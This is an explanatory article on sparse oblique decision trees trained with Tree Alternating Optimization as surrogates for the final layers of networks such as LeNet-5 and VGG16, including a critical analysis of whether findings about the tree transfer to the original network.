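# Sparse decision trees as surrogates for neural networks: what they justify saying about the network

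## Neural networks, decision trees and surrogate models

A surrogate model is a simple, readable model that imitates one too complicated for people to read. The complicated model is often a neural network, and the surrogate is often a decision tree, which classifies an input by putting it through a short series of tests. Researchers have built surrogate trees since the 1990s, but how much such a tree reveals about the network is still open to dispute.

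In *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán trained LeNet-5, a small image-recognition network, on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small grey pictures of clothes, shoes and bags (Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf, 2017). They then kept the network's early layers and replaced the last ones with a decision tree. The tree has 12 leaves for the ten classes of picture and 1,298 non-zero parameters, compared with 59,134 in the layers it replaces. The model with the tree misclassifies 11.7% of the test images, only about one percentage point more than the original network. At one node, 32 of the 400 numbers from the early layers are enough to separate sneakers from a few hundred bags that reached the same node. Does the original network also use these 32 numbers to tell those sneakers from those bags?

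Similar scores do not show that two models make the same predictions or compute them in the same way. The models can make equally many mistakes on different images, and even models that agree on every image can use different computations. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán hold that their findings are guaranteed for the hybrid (the early layers plus the tree) and that experiments support them for the original network. The transfer argument is the inference that what is true of the surrogate is also true of the original network.

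### What a neural network computes

A neural network consists of layers of many small units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation, which goes on to the next layer. A common choice of function is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which returns the sum *a* if it is positive and zero otherwise, written max(0, *a*). ReLU activations are therefore never negative.

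In a fully connected layer, every neuron receives every activation from the layer before. In a convolutional layer, a neuron receives only the activations from a small patch, and neurons at different positions share the same weights, so the layer applies one small pattern detector across the image. Even several layers in, a convolutional neuron depends on only a limited region of the image, called its receptive field. The last convolutional layer of LeNet-5 yields 16 grids of 5 × 5 activations, which are the 400 numbers mentioned above. Fully connected layers then use these numbers to assign the image a class.

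The whole network can be written as *y* = M(F(*x*)), where *x* is the image, F is the feature extractor (the early layers, which turn the image into activations), M is the classifier part (the later layers, which turn activations into a class) and *y* is the output. The person studying the network, rather than its training, determines this division. Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2021) point out in *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* that LeNet-5 divides cleanly between F and M, while some other designs do not.

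A training algorithm sets the network's weights by adjusting them in many small steps to reduce the errors on labelled examples, the training data. Researchers hold back other examples, the test data, because a large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly and still do worse on new ones. Fashion-MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. When Hada and colleagues trained VGG16, a much larger image network, on photographs of 16 kinds of animal, vehicle and scene, it misclassified 0.2% of the training images and 6.79% of the test images.

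Anyone with access to a neural network can read all its weights, but the weights explain very little. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) attribute this to the fact that each neuron's effect depends on what all the others in its layer are doing, which makes its role hard to state in isolation. They also note that networks use a very large number of weak regularities in the data, some of which are accidents of the training set.

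### Decision trees and their splits

A decision tree consists of decision nodes, which hold tests, and leaves, which hold class labels. Suppose a program has to sort photographs of trousers, bags and sandals using two measurements: the item's height-to-width ratio and the share of the frame it fills. The first node, or root, tests whether the ratio is above 2. If it is, the photograph goes to a leaf labelled "trousers". If not, it goes to another node, which tests whether the item fills more than half the frame. If it does, the photograph goes to the leaf "bag", and otherwise to "sandal". An item with a ratio of 0.5 that fills 30% of the frame therefore ends at "sandal", and its path gives the rule that an item is a sandal if its ratio is at most 2 and it fills at most half the frame. *ReasonX* (2026), a paper on reasoning with trees, uses the rule along the path to explain the tree's prediction.

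Both tests in the example compare a single feature with a threshold. Such splits are axis-aligned: on a chart with one feature along each axis, every split is a line parallel to an axis. An oblique split tests a weighted sum of several features,

*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b* ≥ 0,

and on the chart it is a sloping line. If the real boundary between bags and sandals slopes, an axis-aligned tree has to approximate it with a staircase of little cuts, each of which costs a node. An oblique tree needs one node. On the other hand, a weighted sum of 400 activations is hardly easier to read than the network was. Hence the interest in sparse oblique splits, in which most of the weights are exactly zero and only a few features enter each test.

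### Training a surrogate

The usual recipe is teacher-student training. The researcher runs the original network (the teacher) on a set of inputs, records its outputs, and trains the simple model (the student) with those outputs as the labels. The true labels drop out, so a perfect student would repeat the teacher's mistakes. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, write the general aim as a search, within some family of readable models, for the model *g* that makes

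L(*g*, *h*) + λR(*g*)

as small as possible. Here *h* is the teacher, L measures how far *g* departs from it, R measures how complicated *g* is, and the number λ fixes how much departure one will accept for a simpler model. Most surrogates have to match the teacher only on a finite set of examples. What they do elsewhere is left open.

A global surrogate imitates the network on all inputs, while a local one imitates it only near a single input. The best-known local method is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It makes many altered copies of one input, records the network's output for each, and fits a simple model to those outputs, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Imitating the network near one input is easier, but the findings apply only there. A global surrogate allows general statements about the network,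 but it may smooth over regions in which the network behaves differently (*Context-Adaptive Inference*, 2026). The Fashion-MNIST tree is global and uses the same 12 leaves for every picture.

### TREPAN and early rule extraction

In the 1990s several groups tried to turn trained networks into rules. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes decompositional methods, which use the connections inside the network, from pedagogical methods, which use only its inputs and outputs. Many of the decompositional methods searched for rules on the assumption that each neuron is either on or off.

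The best-known pedagogical method is TREPAN, introduced in Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*. TREPAN has the network label the training examples and then grows a tree node by node. It always expands the node with the most agreement to gain, measured as the share of inputs that reach the node times the share of those on which the tree and network disagree. Ordinary algorithms have fewer examples to work with as a tree gets deeper, because every split divides them. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to a node and queries the network for their classes, so that each split is based on at least 1,000 instances. A node can also test more than a single threshold, for example whether at least two out of three conditions hold.

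Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four data sets. On the heart disease data, the network classified 84.5% of the test cases correctly, the TREPAN tree 81.8%, and a tree that the standard algorithm C4.5 learned directly from the data 71.0%. They also reported fidelity, the share of test cases on which the tree and the network give the same answer, which ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Fidelity was lowest on a data set of DNA sequences, where the tree classified 87.6% of the test cases correctly. That tree matched the true labels more often than it matched the network, so a tree's accuracy is a poor measure of its fidelity.

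The networks in the paper's experiments had a single hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of at most 40 neurons, although according to its abstract the method scales to large networks. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that the methods of the whole period worked tolerably on tiny networks and never went beyond them.

### Soft decision trees

Frosst and Hinton returned to the idea in 2017 with soft decision trees. Each internal node computes a weighted sum of all the input features and converts it into a probability of going right, instead of sending the whole input one way. Every leaf therefore receives some share of every input. Because small changes in the weights produce small changes in the output, the tree can be trained by gradient descent, like a neural network.

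On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, a soft tree of depth 8 reached 94.45% test accuracy when trained on the true labels and 96.76% when trained on a mixture of the true labels and a network's predictions. The network itself reached 99.21%, so training on its predictions closed about half of the gap.

Frosst and Hinton proposed using their soft tree instead of the network wherever an explanation is essential, and they wrote that the tree "works in a completely different way". The tree's explanations then don't need to apply to the network, because the tree makes the predictions being explained. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán object that a soft tree is still close to a black box, since an input travels down all the paths and uses all the parameters. This objection is weaker against Frosst and Hinton's own practice of taking the prediction from the single most probable leaf, although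 every node on the path to that leaf still applies weights to all the pixels.

### Why ordinary trees failed on large networks

The standard algorithms, C4.5 and the similar CART, build trees greedily. They pick the split that best separates the classes at the current node, move on to the nodes below, and never revise earlier splits. They also normally use axis-aligned splits. The resulting trees imitate large networks poorly. Hada and colleagues trained a CART tree on the activations of their VGG16 network. The tree had 1,381 nodes and a test error of 21.2%, against 6.79% for the network. It is too large to read, and its error is too far from the network's for it to be a faithful imitation.

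Greedy training and axis-aligned splits are separate faults, and the Fashion-MNIST experiments allow a rough estimate of how much each adds to the error. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán's best CART tree on the 400 activations had 5,567 nodes and a test error of 23.4%. They then kept the axis-aligned splits but replaced the greedy procedure with Tree Alternating Optimization, which revisits the nodes repeatedly to improve the tree as a whole. This reduced the error only to 21.8%, with 4,400 nodes. Oblique splits with the same algorithm reduced it to 11.7%, so on this data set, at least, most of the improvement came from changing the splits.

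In the benchmarks of Xiao and colleagues, ordinary decision trees on the pixels of Fashion-MNIST have an error of about 20%, slightly lower than CART's error on the activations. The settings differ, so the small gap means little, but the network's features evidently did not help the axis-aligned tree. This is probably because the useful information is in combinations of activations, which a tree can hardly capture by testing one activation at a time. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) reports that the fidelity of axis-aligned trees levels off or drops once the imitated network has more than two or three layers, even when the trees are local surrogates fitted around single inputs.

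### Where to put the tree

TREPAN and the soft tree imitate the whole network, from raw input to final class. Their rules refer to inputs a person can look up, such as a patient's measurements or the pixels of an image, but each tree has to reproduce everything the network does, including turning pixels into useful features.

Hada and colleagues leave feature extraction to the network's earlier layers, F, and imitate only the last layers, M, which is much easier for a tree. On MNIST, the best sparse oblique tree they cite that learned directly from pixels had 75 nodes and a test error of 5.69%, while their tree on the activations of LeNet-5 had 27 nodes and an error of 1.67%. The drawback is that the rules now refer to neurons, and a rule about neuron 212 means little to someone who does not know what neuron 212 responds to. Any claim that transfers from the tree to the network is about how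 M turns activations into classes, and does not explain how F produces those activations.

A tree can also approximate a single neuron. Researchers have done this with OthelloGPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, by fitting trees that predict one neuron's activation from the state of the squares. Such a tree describes which board states activate the neuron, but not how the rest of the network uses that activation.

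Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán contrast their tree with two other tools for explaining networks, saliency maps and Shapley values, which they think lack comparable support. A saliency map is an image showing how strongly each input pixel is thought to affect the network's output. A Shapley value is a feature's average marginal contribution to an output, over all the orders in which the features can be added.

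## The sparse hybrid tree: how it is built and what was reported

The method begins with a finished network, M(F(*x*)), and changes only its second half. F stays exactly as it is. A sparse oblique tree T takes the place of M, which gives the hybrid

*y* = T(F(*x*)).

For any image, the original network and the hybrid compute the same activations, *z* = F(*x*), so any difference in their outputs must come from T and M.

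### The training pairs

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán run every training image *x*ₙ through F and record its activations, *z*ₙ = F(*x*ₙ). They then run the activations through M and record the predicted class, *y*′ₙ = M(*z*ₙ). The tree learns from the pairs (*z*ₙ, *y*′ₙ), without using the pixels. For Fashion-MNIST there are 60,000 pairs, each with 400 activations and one of ten classes.

Hada and colleagues labelled the activations with the true classes instead of the network's outputs. They consider the two choices equivalent because their networks make almost no mistakes on the training images. The error counts support this for VGG16, which gets about 32 of its 16,000 training images wrong, and for LeNet-5, which gets about three of the 60,000 MNIST digits wrong. The choice matters more on Fashion-MNIST. The tree's training error is 5.4% and the network's is about one point lower, so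 the network's answer differs from the true label on roughly 2,600 images. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán recommend the true labels to anyone who only wants the most accurate hybrid. For explaining the network, its own outputs are the better target because they include its mistakes.

The paper describes the tree as approximately functionally equivalent to M if the tree's predictions are identical or very close to M's on the training and test data. It does not require the tree and M to be the same mathematical function, on the grounds that real images occupy only a tiny region of the space of possible activations, and the training and test images give an estimate of where that region lies. It sets no numerical threshold for "very close".

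### What the tree minimises

The training algorithm is Tree Alternating Optimization (TAO), which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali introduced in *Alternating Optimization of Decision Trees, with Application to Learning Sparse Oblique Trees* (2018). Each decision node *i* has a list of weights *w*ᵢ, one per activation, and a bias *b*ᵢ. An example goes to the right child if *w*ᵢ·*z* + *b*ᵢ ≥ 0 and to the left child otherwise. Each leaf has a class label. Writing Θ for all these parameters together, TAO tries to make

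E(Θ) = Σₙ L(*y*′ₙ, T(*z*ₙ; Θ)) + λ Σᵢ ‖*w*ᵢ‖₁

as small as possible. The first sum runs over the training examples. In the simplest case L is 1 if the tree gives the wrong class and 0 if it gives the right one, so the sum is just the number of errors. The second sum runs over the decision nodes, and ‖*w*ᵢ‖₁, the L1 norm, is the sum of the absolute values of the weights at node *i*. The number λ fixes the price of a unit of weight.

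An L1 penalty makes many weights exactly zero. Reducing a weight from 0.02 to 0.01 lowers the penalty as much as reducing it from 1.02 to 1.01, so a weight that does too little to reduce the loss shrinks all the way to zero. A penalty on squared weights doesn't have this effect, because the same reduction lowers the penalty by less as the weight gets smaller.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train networks, fails on this objective. A tiny change in a node's weights usually moves no example across the split, so the number of errors stays the same and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. For the same reason, the tree passes no training signal back to F, and Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán cannot train F and T together. They do not consider this a drawback when the aim is to understand the features the network already has.

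Finding the best possible tree is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. TAO therefore takes a tree with a fixed layout and improves its parameters step by step. The starting tree can come from CART, the greedy algorithm described earlier, or be a complete binary tree with random weights. Hada and colleagues started from random trees of depth 5 for LeNet-5 and depth 6 for VGG16.

### Why nodes can be updated separately

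Take two nodes, neither of which lies below the other. Every example follows a single path from the root to a leaf, so no example passes through both nodes. The loss is a sum over examples and therefore splits into

L = Lᵢ(*θ*ᵢ) + Lⱼ(*θ*ⱼ) + constant,

where *θ*ᵢ and *θ*ⱼ are the parameters of the two nodes and the constant covers the examples that reach neither of them. The penalty is a sum over nodes and splits in the same way. As long as the rest of the tree stays fixed, the best choice at one node does not depend on the choice at the other. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call this the separability condition. It holds for all the nodes at a given depth, so TAO can update a whole level of the tree at once, in parallel.

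### The problem at a single node

Suppose TAO is updating one decision node while the rest of the tree stays fixed. The nodes above it determine which examples reach it, and these examples are called the node's reduced set. The nodes below it form two fixed subtrees, one on each side, so TAO can work out which class each example in the reduced set would get on either side.

If only one side gives the right class, that side becomes the example's pseudolabel. If both sides give the right class, or both give a wrong one, the node's decision doesn't affect the error, and Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali call the example a "don't-care" point. The remaining examples form an ordinary two-class problem, left against right, where the goal is to find a weighted sum of activations that sends as many examples as possible to the side in their pseudolabel. With other kinds of loss, each example is also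 weighted by the difference between its losses on the two sides, so mistakes that add more loss count for more.

The reduced problem in TAO is based on the number of errors the whole tree makes. CART instead splits the data into two groups that are as pure as possible, meaning each is dominated by one class, and purity is only indirectly related to the finished tree's errors.

For an axis-aligned split, TAO can solve the reduced problem exactly by trying every feature and threshold. For an oblique split, the problem is again NP-hard, so the later papers use logistic regression with an L1 penalty, a standard method that replaces the count of errors with a smooth loss. A leaf needs no approximation, because the label that gives the fewest errors is the most common class among the examples that reach it.

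### A node update by hand

Suppose a decision node has two leaves, "bag" on the left and "sneaker" on the right. Five images reach the node, each with only two activations.

| Image | *z*₁ | *z*₂ | Class | Pseudolabel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | sneaker | right |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | sneaker | right |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | bag | left |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | bag | left |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | sandal | none |

Image 5 has no pseudolabel because neither leaf says "sandal". It will be wrong whatever the node does.

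Suppose the node's current test is *z*₁ + *z*₂ − 3.5 ≥ 0. Only image 1 passes it and goes right. The other four go left to "bag", which is wrong for image 2 and for the sandal. With λ = 0.1, the node's share of the objective is 2 errors plus a penalty of 0.1 × (1 + 1), or 2.2.

To keep the arithmetic simple, each weight here is −1, 0 or 1. The test *z*₁ − *z*₂ ≥ 0 sends images 1 to 4 to the correct sides and only the sandal to the wrong one, so its total is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The test *z*₁ − 1.5 ≥ 0 also sends the four images to the correct sides, but it has only one non-zero weight, so its total is 1 + 0.1 = 1.1. No test on *z*₂ alone can do as well, because images 1 and 3 have the same *z*₂ and belong on opposite sides. The update therefore replaces *z*₁ − *z*₂ ≥ 0 with *z*₁ − 1.5 ≥ 0.

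The new test gives *z*₂ a weight of zero because *z*₁ is sufficient and a second nonzero weight would increase the sparsity penalty. But *z*₂ does carry information about the class. Bags have higher values of it on average, and a test that uses it sorts the images equally well.

The same example shows how pruning happens. If both weights are zero, all five images go to the same side, which gives three errors and no penalty, for a total of 3. The test on *z*₁ gives a total of 1 + λ, which is lower only when λ is below 2. When λ is above 2, setting both weights to zero gives the lowest total, and the node no longer separates the images.

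(Without the restriction to −1, 0 and 1, one could shrink the weights and the bias together, which would reduce the penalty without changing any decision. Logistic regression does not allow this, because its loss depends on how far each example lies from the boundary as well as on which side.)

In the Fashion-MNIST tree, the node that separates sneakers from bags poses the same problem on a larger scale. It receives 6,439 training images with 400 activations each, and 32 of its weights end up nonzero.

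### Order, stopping and pruning

Each pass of TAO starts at the deepest level of the tree and works up to the root. Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali also tried going from top to bottom and alternating between the two directions, and found little difference. Hada and colleagues ran 40 passes for each tree. One pass takes at most as much computation as fitting one logistic regression per level of the tree, each on the whole training set.

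If TAO accepts an update only when it improves on the old parameters, the objective never increases. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán add that this check is often unnecessary in practice. The algorithm eventually stops at a local optimum, a tree that TAO cannot improve by changing one set of nodes while the others stay fixed. This tree is not guaranteed to be close to the best possible one, and it depends on the starting tree.

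TAO waits until the last pass to prune the tree, because a branch that is empty earlier may receive examples again after a later update. A node whose weights are all zero sends every example to the same child, so TAO removes the node and keeps that child. It also removes branches that no training example reaches, and it replaces any subtree whose examples all have the same class with a single leaf. TAO can shrink a tree this way, but it never adds nodes.

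Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali (2018) measured directly how much the repeated updates contribute. They trained a greedy CART tree with oblique splits on the pixels of MNIST, which gave 410 decision nodes and a test error of 11.03%. Running TAO on this tree with almost no penalty reduced it to 230 decision nodes and the error to 5.66%. A stronger penalty left 37 decision nodes, with fewer than 1% of their weights non-zero, and an error of 5.69%. The starting tree already had oblique splits, so the optimisation alone roughly halved the error. On Fashion-MNIST, where the algorithm stayed the same and the splits changed, most of the gain came from the splits. Evidently a good tree needs both oblique splits and this optimisation, and greedy training loses much of the benefit of oblique splits.

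### The 2025 change to the penalty

In trees trained with ordinary TAO, the root uses many more features than the nodes near the leaves. This makes the root the hardest test to read, although every image has to pass through it. It happens because the loss at a node is summed over all the examples that reach it, while the penalty per unit of weight is λ at every node. At the root of the Fashion-MNIST tree, 60,000 examples contribute to the loss, so even a weight that helps only a small fraction of them lowers the loss by more than it adds to the penalty.

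Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán therefore multiply the penalty at each node by a power of the number of examples that reach it. If that number is Nᵢ, the new penalty is

λ Σᵢ Nᵢ^α ‖*w*ᵢ‖₁,

where α can be any real number, including a negative one. (For a node that no example reaches, they set the factor to 1.) Dividing the problem at node *i* by Nᵢ shows what α does. The node then minimises its average loss per example plus λ′‖*w*ᵢ‖₁, with

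λ′ = λNᵢ^(α−1).

When α is 1, λ′ is the same at every node. When α is below 1, λ′ is smaller at nodes with more examples, and the root becomes dense. Ordinary TAO is the case α = 0, in which λ′ at the sneaker node, which has 6,439 images, would be about nine times as high as at the root. When α is above 1, the root becomes sparser than the nodes below it.

Under the new objective, TAO's update for node *i* needs only a different λ. Nᵢ depends on the weights of all the nodes above node *i*, but those nodes are fixed during the update, so Nᵢ is a constant. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán conclude that the theorems behind TAO still apply. Strictly speaking, this is too strong, because changing a node also changes how many examples reach the nodes below it, and therefore their penalties. The update ignores this, so the objective can sometimes go up when α is not 0. The reported error rates do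 not depend on whether the theorems apply, since they come from running the finished trees on images.

The trees in the paper show the expected pattern. Of the root's 400 weights, 341 are non-zero with λ = 100 and α = −0.25, 253 with λ = 1 and α = 0.25, and 122 with λ = 0.001 and α = 1. Because λ also changes, this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of α. When the authors held λ at 1 and varied only α, the number of non-zero parameters in the whole tree fell from around 5,000 at α = −1 to 220 at α = 0.6. They report roughly similar test errors for α between −1 and 0.5, so the sparsest of these trees is just outside that range.

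If α is too high, the tree collapses. At α = 0.5, the penalty at the root is λ√60,000, or about 245λ. With λ = 100, this penalty rules out any oblique split at the root, but with λ = 0.1 the tree still performs well.

### LeNet-5 on Fashion-MNIST

The best Fashion-MNIST tree, with α = 1, has a test error of 11.7%. The depth limit was 5, and the finished tree has a depth of 4 and eleven decision nodes. The part of the network it replaces uses 59,134 weights and biases to turn the 400 activations into 120 new ones, then 84, and finally ten class scores. An image that reaches the "sneaker" leaf passes through four tests with 122, 143, 148 and 32 non-zero weights, 445 in total.

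Harder distinctions use more weights. The node that separates coats from shirts uses 193, the most of any node just above the leaves, while the one that separates trousers from T-shirts uses 51. The root mostly separates shoes and bags from clothes.

The tree has 12 leaves for ten classes because dresses and bags have two leaves each. One of the two "dress" leaves is on the side of the shoes and bags and holds 1,658 training images, so the root separates roughly a quarter of the 6,000 dresses from the other clothes. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán describe these as minor misclassifications by the root. They do little harm, because a later node separates these dresses from the bags. Such a split can survive because a dress that gets the right label on either side is a don't-care point for the root in the reduced problem. It would therefore be rash to infer from the root's weights that the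 network represents these dresses as similar to shoes.

The gap between the hybrid and the network is about one percentage point on both training and test images. The axis-aligned CART tree on the same activations has a depth of 31 and 5,567 nodes. Its training error of 8.7% is not far above the hybrid's 5.4%, but its test error of 23.4% is twice the hybrid's. Most of what its nodes add is specific to the training images.

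In an earlier experiment with LeNet-5, Hada and colleagues used MNIST digits and a version of the network with 800 activations. The test error was 0.61% for the network and 1.67% for the chosen tree. They call these very close, and in absolute terms they are, since the gap is again about one percentage point. But the network gets 61 of the 10,000 test digits wrong and the tree 167, so well over half of the tree's errors are on digits the network classifies correctly.

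### VGG16 on 16 classes of ImageNet

The largest network that Hada and colleagues tried is VGG16. They used 16 classes of photographs from ImageNet, with 1,000 training, 100 validation and 200 test images per class, and reduced the images to 64 × 64 pixels. The last convolutional layer outputs 8,192 activations. The tree takes these as input and replaces the fully connected layers, which have about 50 million weights.

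| Classifier on the VGG16 activations | Nodes | Activations used | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network (M) | – | 8,192 | 0.2% | 6.79% |
| TAO tree, λ = 0.01 | 51 | 4,423 | 0% | 7.62% |
| TAO tree, λ = 1 | 39 | 1,366 | 0% | 7.90% |
| TAO tree, λ = 33 | 31 | 408 | 1.79% | 9.56% |
| CART tree | 1,381 | 619 | 1.97% | 21.2% |

Hada and colleagues chose the tree with λ = 1 as their surrogate. It has 20 leaves for the 16 classes, uses 17% of the activations, and misclassifies about 36 more of the 3,200 test images than the network does. The tree with λ = 33 has one leaf per class and uses only 5% of the activations, but its error is 1.7 points higher than that of the λ = 1 tree.

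In the first of two control experiments, Hada and colleagues replaced the tree with a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the activations for each class and picks the highest. Its test error was 8.04% with all its weights available and 9.84% with about 83% of them at zero. The dense version is almost as accurate as the tree. This suggests that VGG16 has already largely separated these 16 classes by its last convolutional layer, so several kinds of simple model can classify the images from those activations. An error close to the network's is therefore weak evidence that a model works the way M does. Hada and colleagues favor the tree because the linear model failed when they used each of them to choose which activations to change in the network.

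The second control tests whether the tree might use few activations per class only because the L1 penalty favors small sets of features in any data. Hada and colleagues multiplied the activations by an orthogonal matrix, which mixes all 8,192 of them together without losing information. An oblique tree with no penalty can undo the mixing by adjusting its weights, and it reached the same error as before. With a penalty of λ = 1, the tree still used all 8,192 mixed features. It became sparse only at λ = 45, where it used 335 features and had a test error of 11.3%, compared with 9.56% for the tree that used 408 of the original activations. The penalty alone therefore does not explain the sparsity. In this network, individual neurons carry more information about particular classes than arbitrary mixtures of neurons do.

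### A hierarchy that seems to follow the background

Hada and colleagues noticed that the tree with one leaf per class seems to group the 16 classes more by the objects' surroundings than by the objects themselves. One branch holds the warplane, airliner, school bus, fire engine and sports car, which they describe as man-made things often found on roads. The container ship and speedboat are on the other side of the tree, in a branch with the killer whale, bald eagle and coral reef. The land animals (tiger cat, white wolf, goose, Siberian husky and lion) form another branch. The goldfish is separate from these groups, and in the training images goldfish are in bowls rather than the sea.

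If the network does rely on backgrounds, it may misclassify an object in an unusual place, such as the paper's example of a bald eagle standing on a road. Such reliance would fit earlier findings that image classifiers sometimes use the background. The shape of the objects is unlikely to explain why the tree groups the ships with the whale. The tree's layout stayed the same over a wide range of λ, which suggests that the grouping does not depend on one particular setting.

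There is still little evidence that the network itself contains this hierarchy. A binary tree arranges its classes in a hierarchy whether or not the network has one, and people are good at finding a theme in a list afterwards. The theme also fits some classes poorly. Aeroplanes count as things on roads, and the goldfish leaf hangs from the same node as the branch of vehicles, so the first split puts goldfish with fire engines. Hada and colleagues found the pattern by inspecting the tree, and they do not report testing the network on objects with changed backgrounds. The hierarchy is a good hypothesis about the network, but until someone runs that test, it is established only for the tree.

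### What the group has tried so far

The published tests of this method cover two networks, LeNet-5 and VGG16, and three image datasets with at most 16 classes. Both networks are old and small by current standards, and both have the clean division between F and M that the method needs. In slides from October 2025, Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán list two directions for future work: training the network and the tree together, and using sparse oblique trees to probe large language models. Probing a model means training a small classifier on its activations to find out what information they contain.

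Neither project appears in the group's list of TAO papers at the University of California, Merced. The list includes two papers for a 2026 pattern recognition conference. One uses forests (collections of trees) to make neural networks run faster, and the other is about pruning trees to make them easier to read. A 2022 paper applied sparse oblique trees to language, but to interpret data sets rather than networks. The group released new code for TAO in July 2026, so others can now try the method on larger networks. On the same page, the group warns that many figures in the journal version of Hada and colleagues' paper have wrong labels, and refers readers to the preprint.

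### The claim about the original network

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write that their findings are "guaranteed to be correct for hybrid model" and, for the original network, "verified to hold well empirically". The guarantee needs no experiment because the tree is part of the hybrid and its weights can be read directly. For the original network, they rely on the similar error rates and on experiments in which they changed the network's activations or edited an image and observed the output.

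The abstract of the 2025 paper makes a stronger claim, that small subsets of neurons are "entirely responsible" for the classification into specific classes, and it does not distinguish between the hybrid and the network. Hada and colleagues are more careful about the same kind of evidence. They call it risky to assume that the network uses a feature because the tree does, and say only that their insights held in the network for most of the training and test images.

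## Explaining the surrogate and explaining the original network

Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán write that the tree makes the hybrid easier to explain and that this explainability, because the tree represents M well, "transfers to the original CNN" (a CNN is a convolutional network). Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. A statement, such as "32 activations decide between sneakers and bags", is true of the tree.
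2. The tree and the network give the same outputs on the observed data.
3. Two models that give the same outputs on the observed data share the property that the statement describes.
4. The statement is therefore true of the network.

Premise 1 is secure as long as it only describes the tree's weights. Adding that the node detects the hollow at the front of a shoe requires interpreting what the 32 neurons respond to.

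Premise 2 has to be checked by measurement, and in practice it holds only approximately. The error rates of the Fashion-MNIST hybrid and its network differ by about one percentage point, so the two must give different answers on at least about 600 of the 60,000 training images. *ReasonX*, which presents software for querying surrogate trees, explicitly treats high fidelity as an assumption users need to reason from the tree to the black box.

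Premise 3 usually goes unstated, and comparing outputs cannot establish it. Two pupils who hand in identical answers get the same mark, but one may have copied from the other, so identical answers don't show that the pupils used the same method. Likewise, whether premise 3 is true of a tree and a network depends on whether the statement is about their outputs or about how they produce them.

### Five kinds of claim

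People may want to use a surrogate tree to support at least five kinds of claim about a network.

| Kind of claim | Example |
|---|---|
| Predictions on familiar inputs | The network will label this ordinary picture of a sneaker "sneaker". |
| Predictions on unfamiliar inputs | It will still do so if the picture is upside down. |
| Which features the network relies on | It uses these 32 activations to tell the sneaker from a bag. |
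| How the network computes its answer | It separates shoes and bags from clothes first, and sneakers from bags later. |
| Whether its decisions are fair or lawful | A network that screens loan applications does not refuse people because of their race. |

For pictures already in the data, predictions transfer trivially, because the output is what the tree and the network agree on. For new pictures from the same source, the inference is statistical. If the two models agreed on 95% of 10,000 randomly chosen test images, their rate of agreement on further images of that sort would very probably be within half a percentage point of 95%. For single cases, *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) recommends a simple safeguard when the decision is important, which is running both models on the case and checking that they agree before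 using one to explain the other. Claims about familiar predictions are the safest of the five but also the least useful, since anyone who has the network can run it.

A surrogate's agreement with the network on familiar inputs is much weaker evidence that the two will agree on unfamiliar ones. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a small network on California housing data, using only homes in the middle 80% of the income distribution, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The paper measured fidelity with R², which is 1 if the surrogate reproduces the network's outputs exactly and 0 if it does no better than always giving their average. R² was about 0.65 on both the middle homes and the richest tenth, but only 0.289 on the poorest tenth. One could not have predicted from the middle figure alone that fidelity would drop at only one end of the distribution.

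A linear surrogate with an R² of 0.65 imitates its model poorly, so these numbers do not indicate what size to expect for a good tree. But the same cause applies to the tree. M assigns a class to every possible list of 400 activations, while the tree is fitted to M on at most 60,000 of them, the ones produced by the Fashion-MNIST training images.

### Two features that are always equal

Suppose two activations, *z*₁ and *z*₂, are equal on every image in the training and test data. The network uses only *z*₁ and classifies an image as "sneaker" if *z*₁ is at least 1.5. The tree applies the same threshold to *z*₂ and does not use *z*₁. The tree and the network then agree on every image in the data.

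A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone would change the output for some inputs. The tree relies on *z*₂, but the network does not. If someone set *z*₂ to zero on a picture of a sneaker, only the tree's output would change. Premises 1 and 2 of the transfer argument are true here, premise 2 perfectly so, but the conclusion is false, so premise 3 fails for claims about reliance.

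Collecting more images of the same kind would not reveal the mistake. Better training would not prevent it either, because a test on *z*₁ and the same test on *z*₂ have equal loss and penalty, so TAO's objective does not favor the activation that the network uses. If *z*₂ were always twice *z*₁, the objective would even favor *z*₂, regardless of how M used it, because the tree could make the same decisions with half the weight, halving the L1 penalty.

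Exact duplicates are probably rare in a trained network, but near-duplicates should be common. Neighbouring convolutional neurons share a pattern detector and their patches overlap, so their activations will often rise and fall together. In LeNet-5, M's layers are fully connected, and ordinary training hardly ever makes a weight exactly zero. M's output therefore almost certainly depends on the 368 activations to which the sneaker node gives no weight, though their influence may be too small to change the class.

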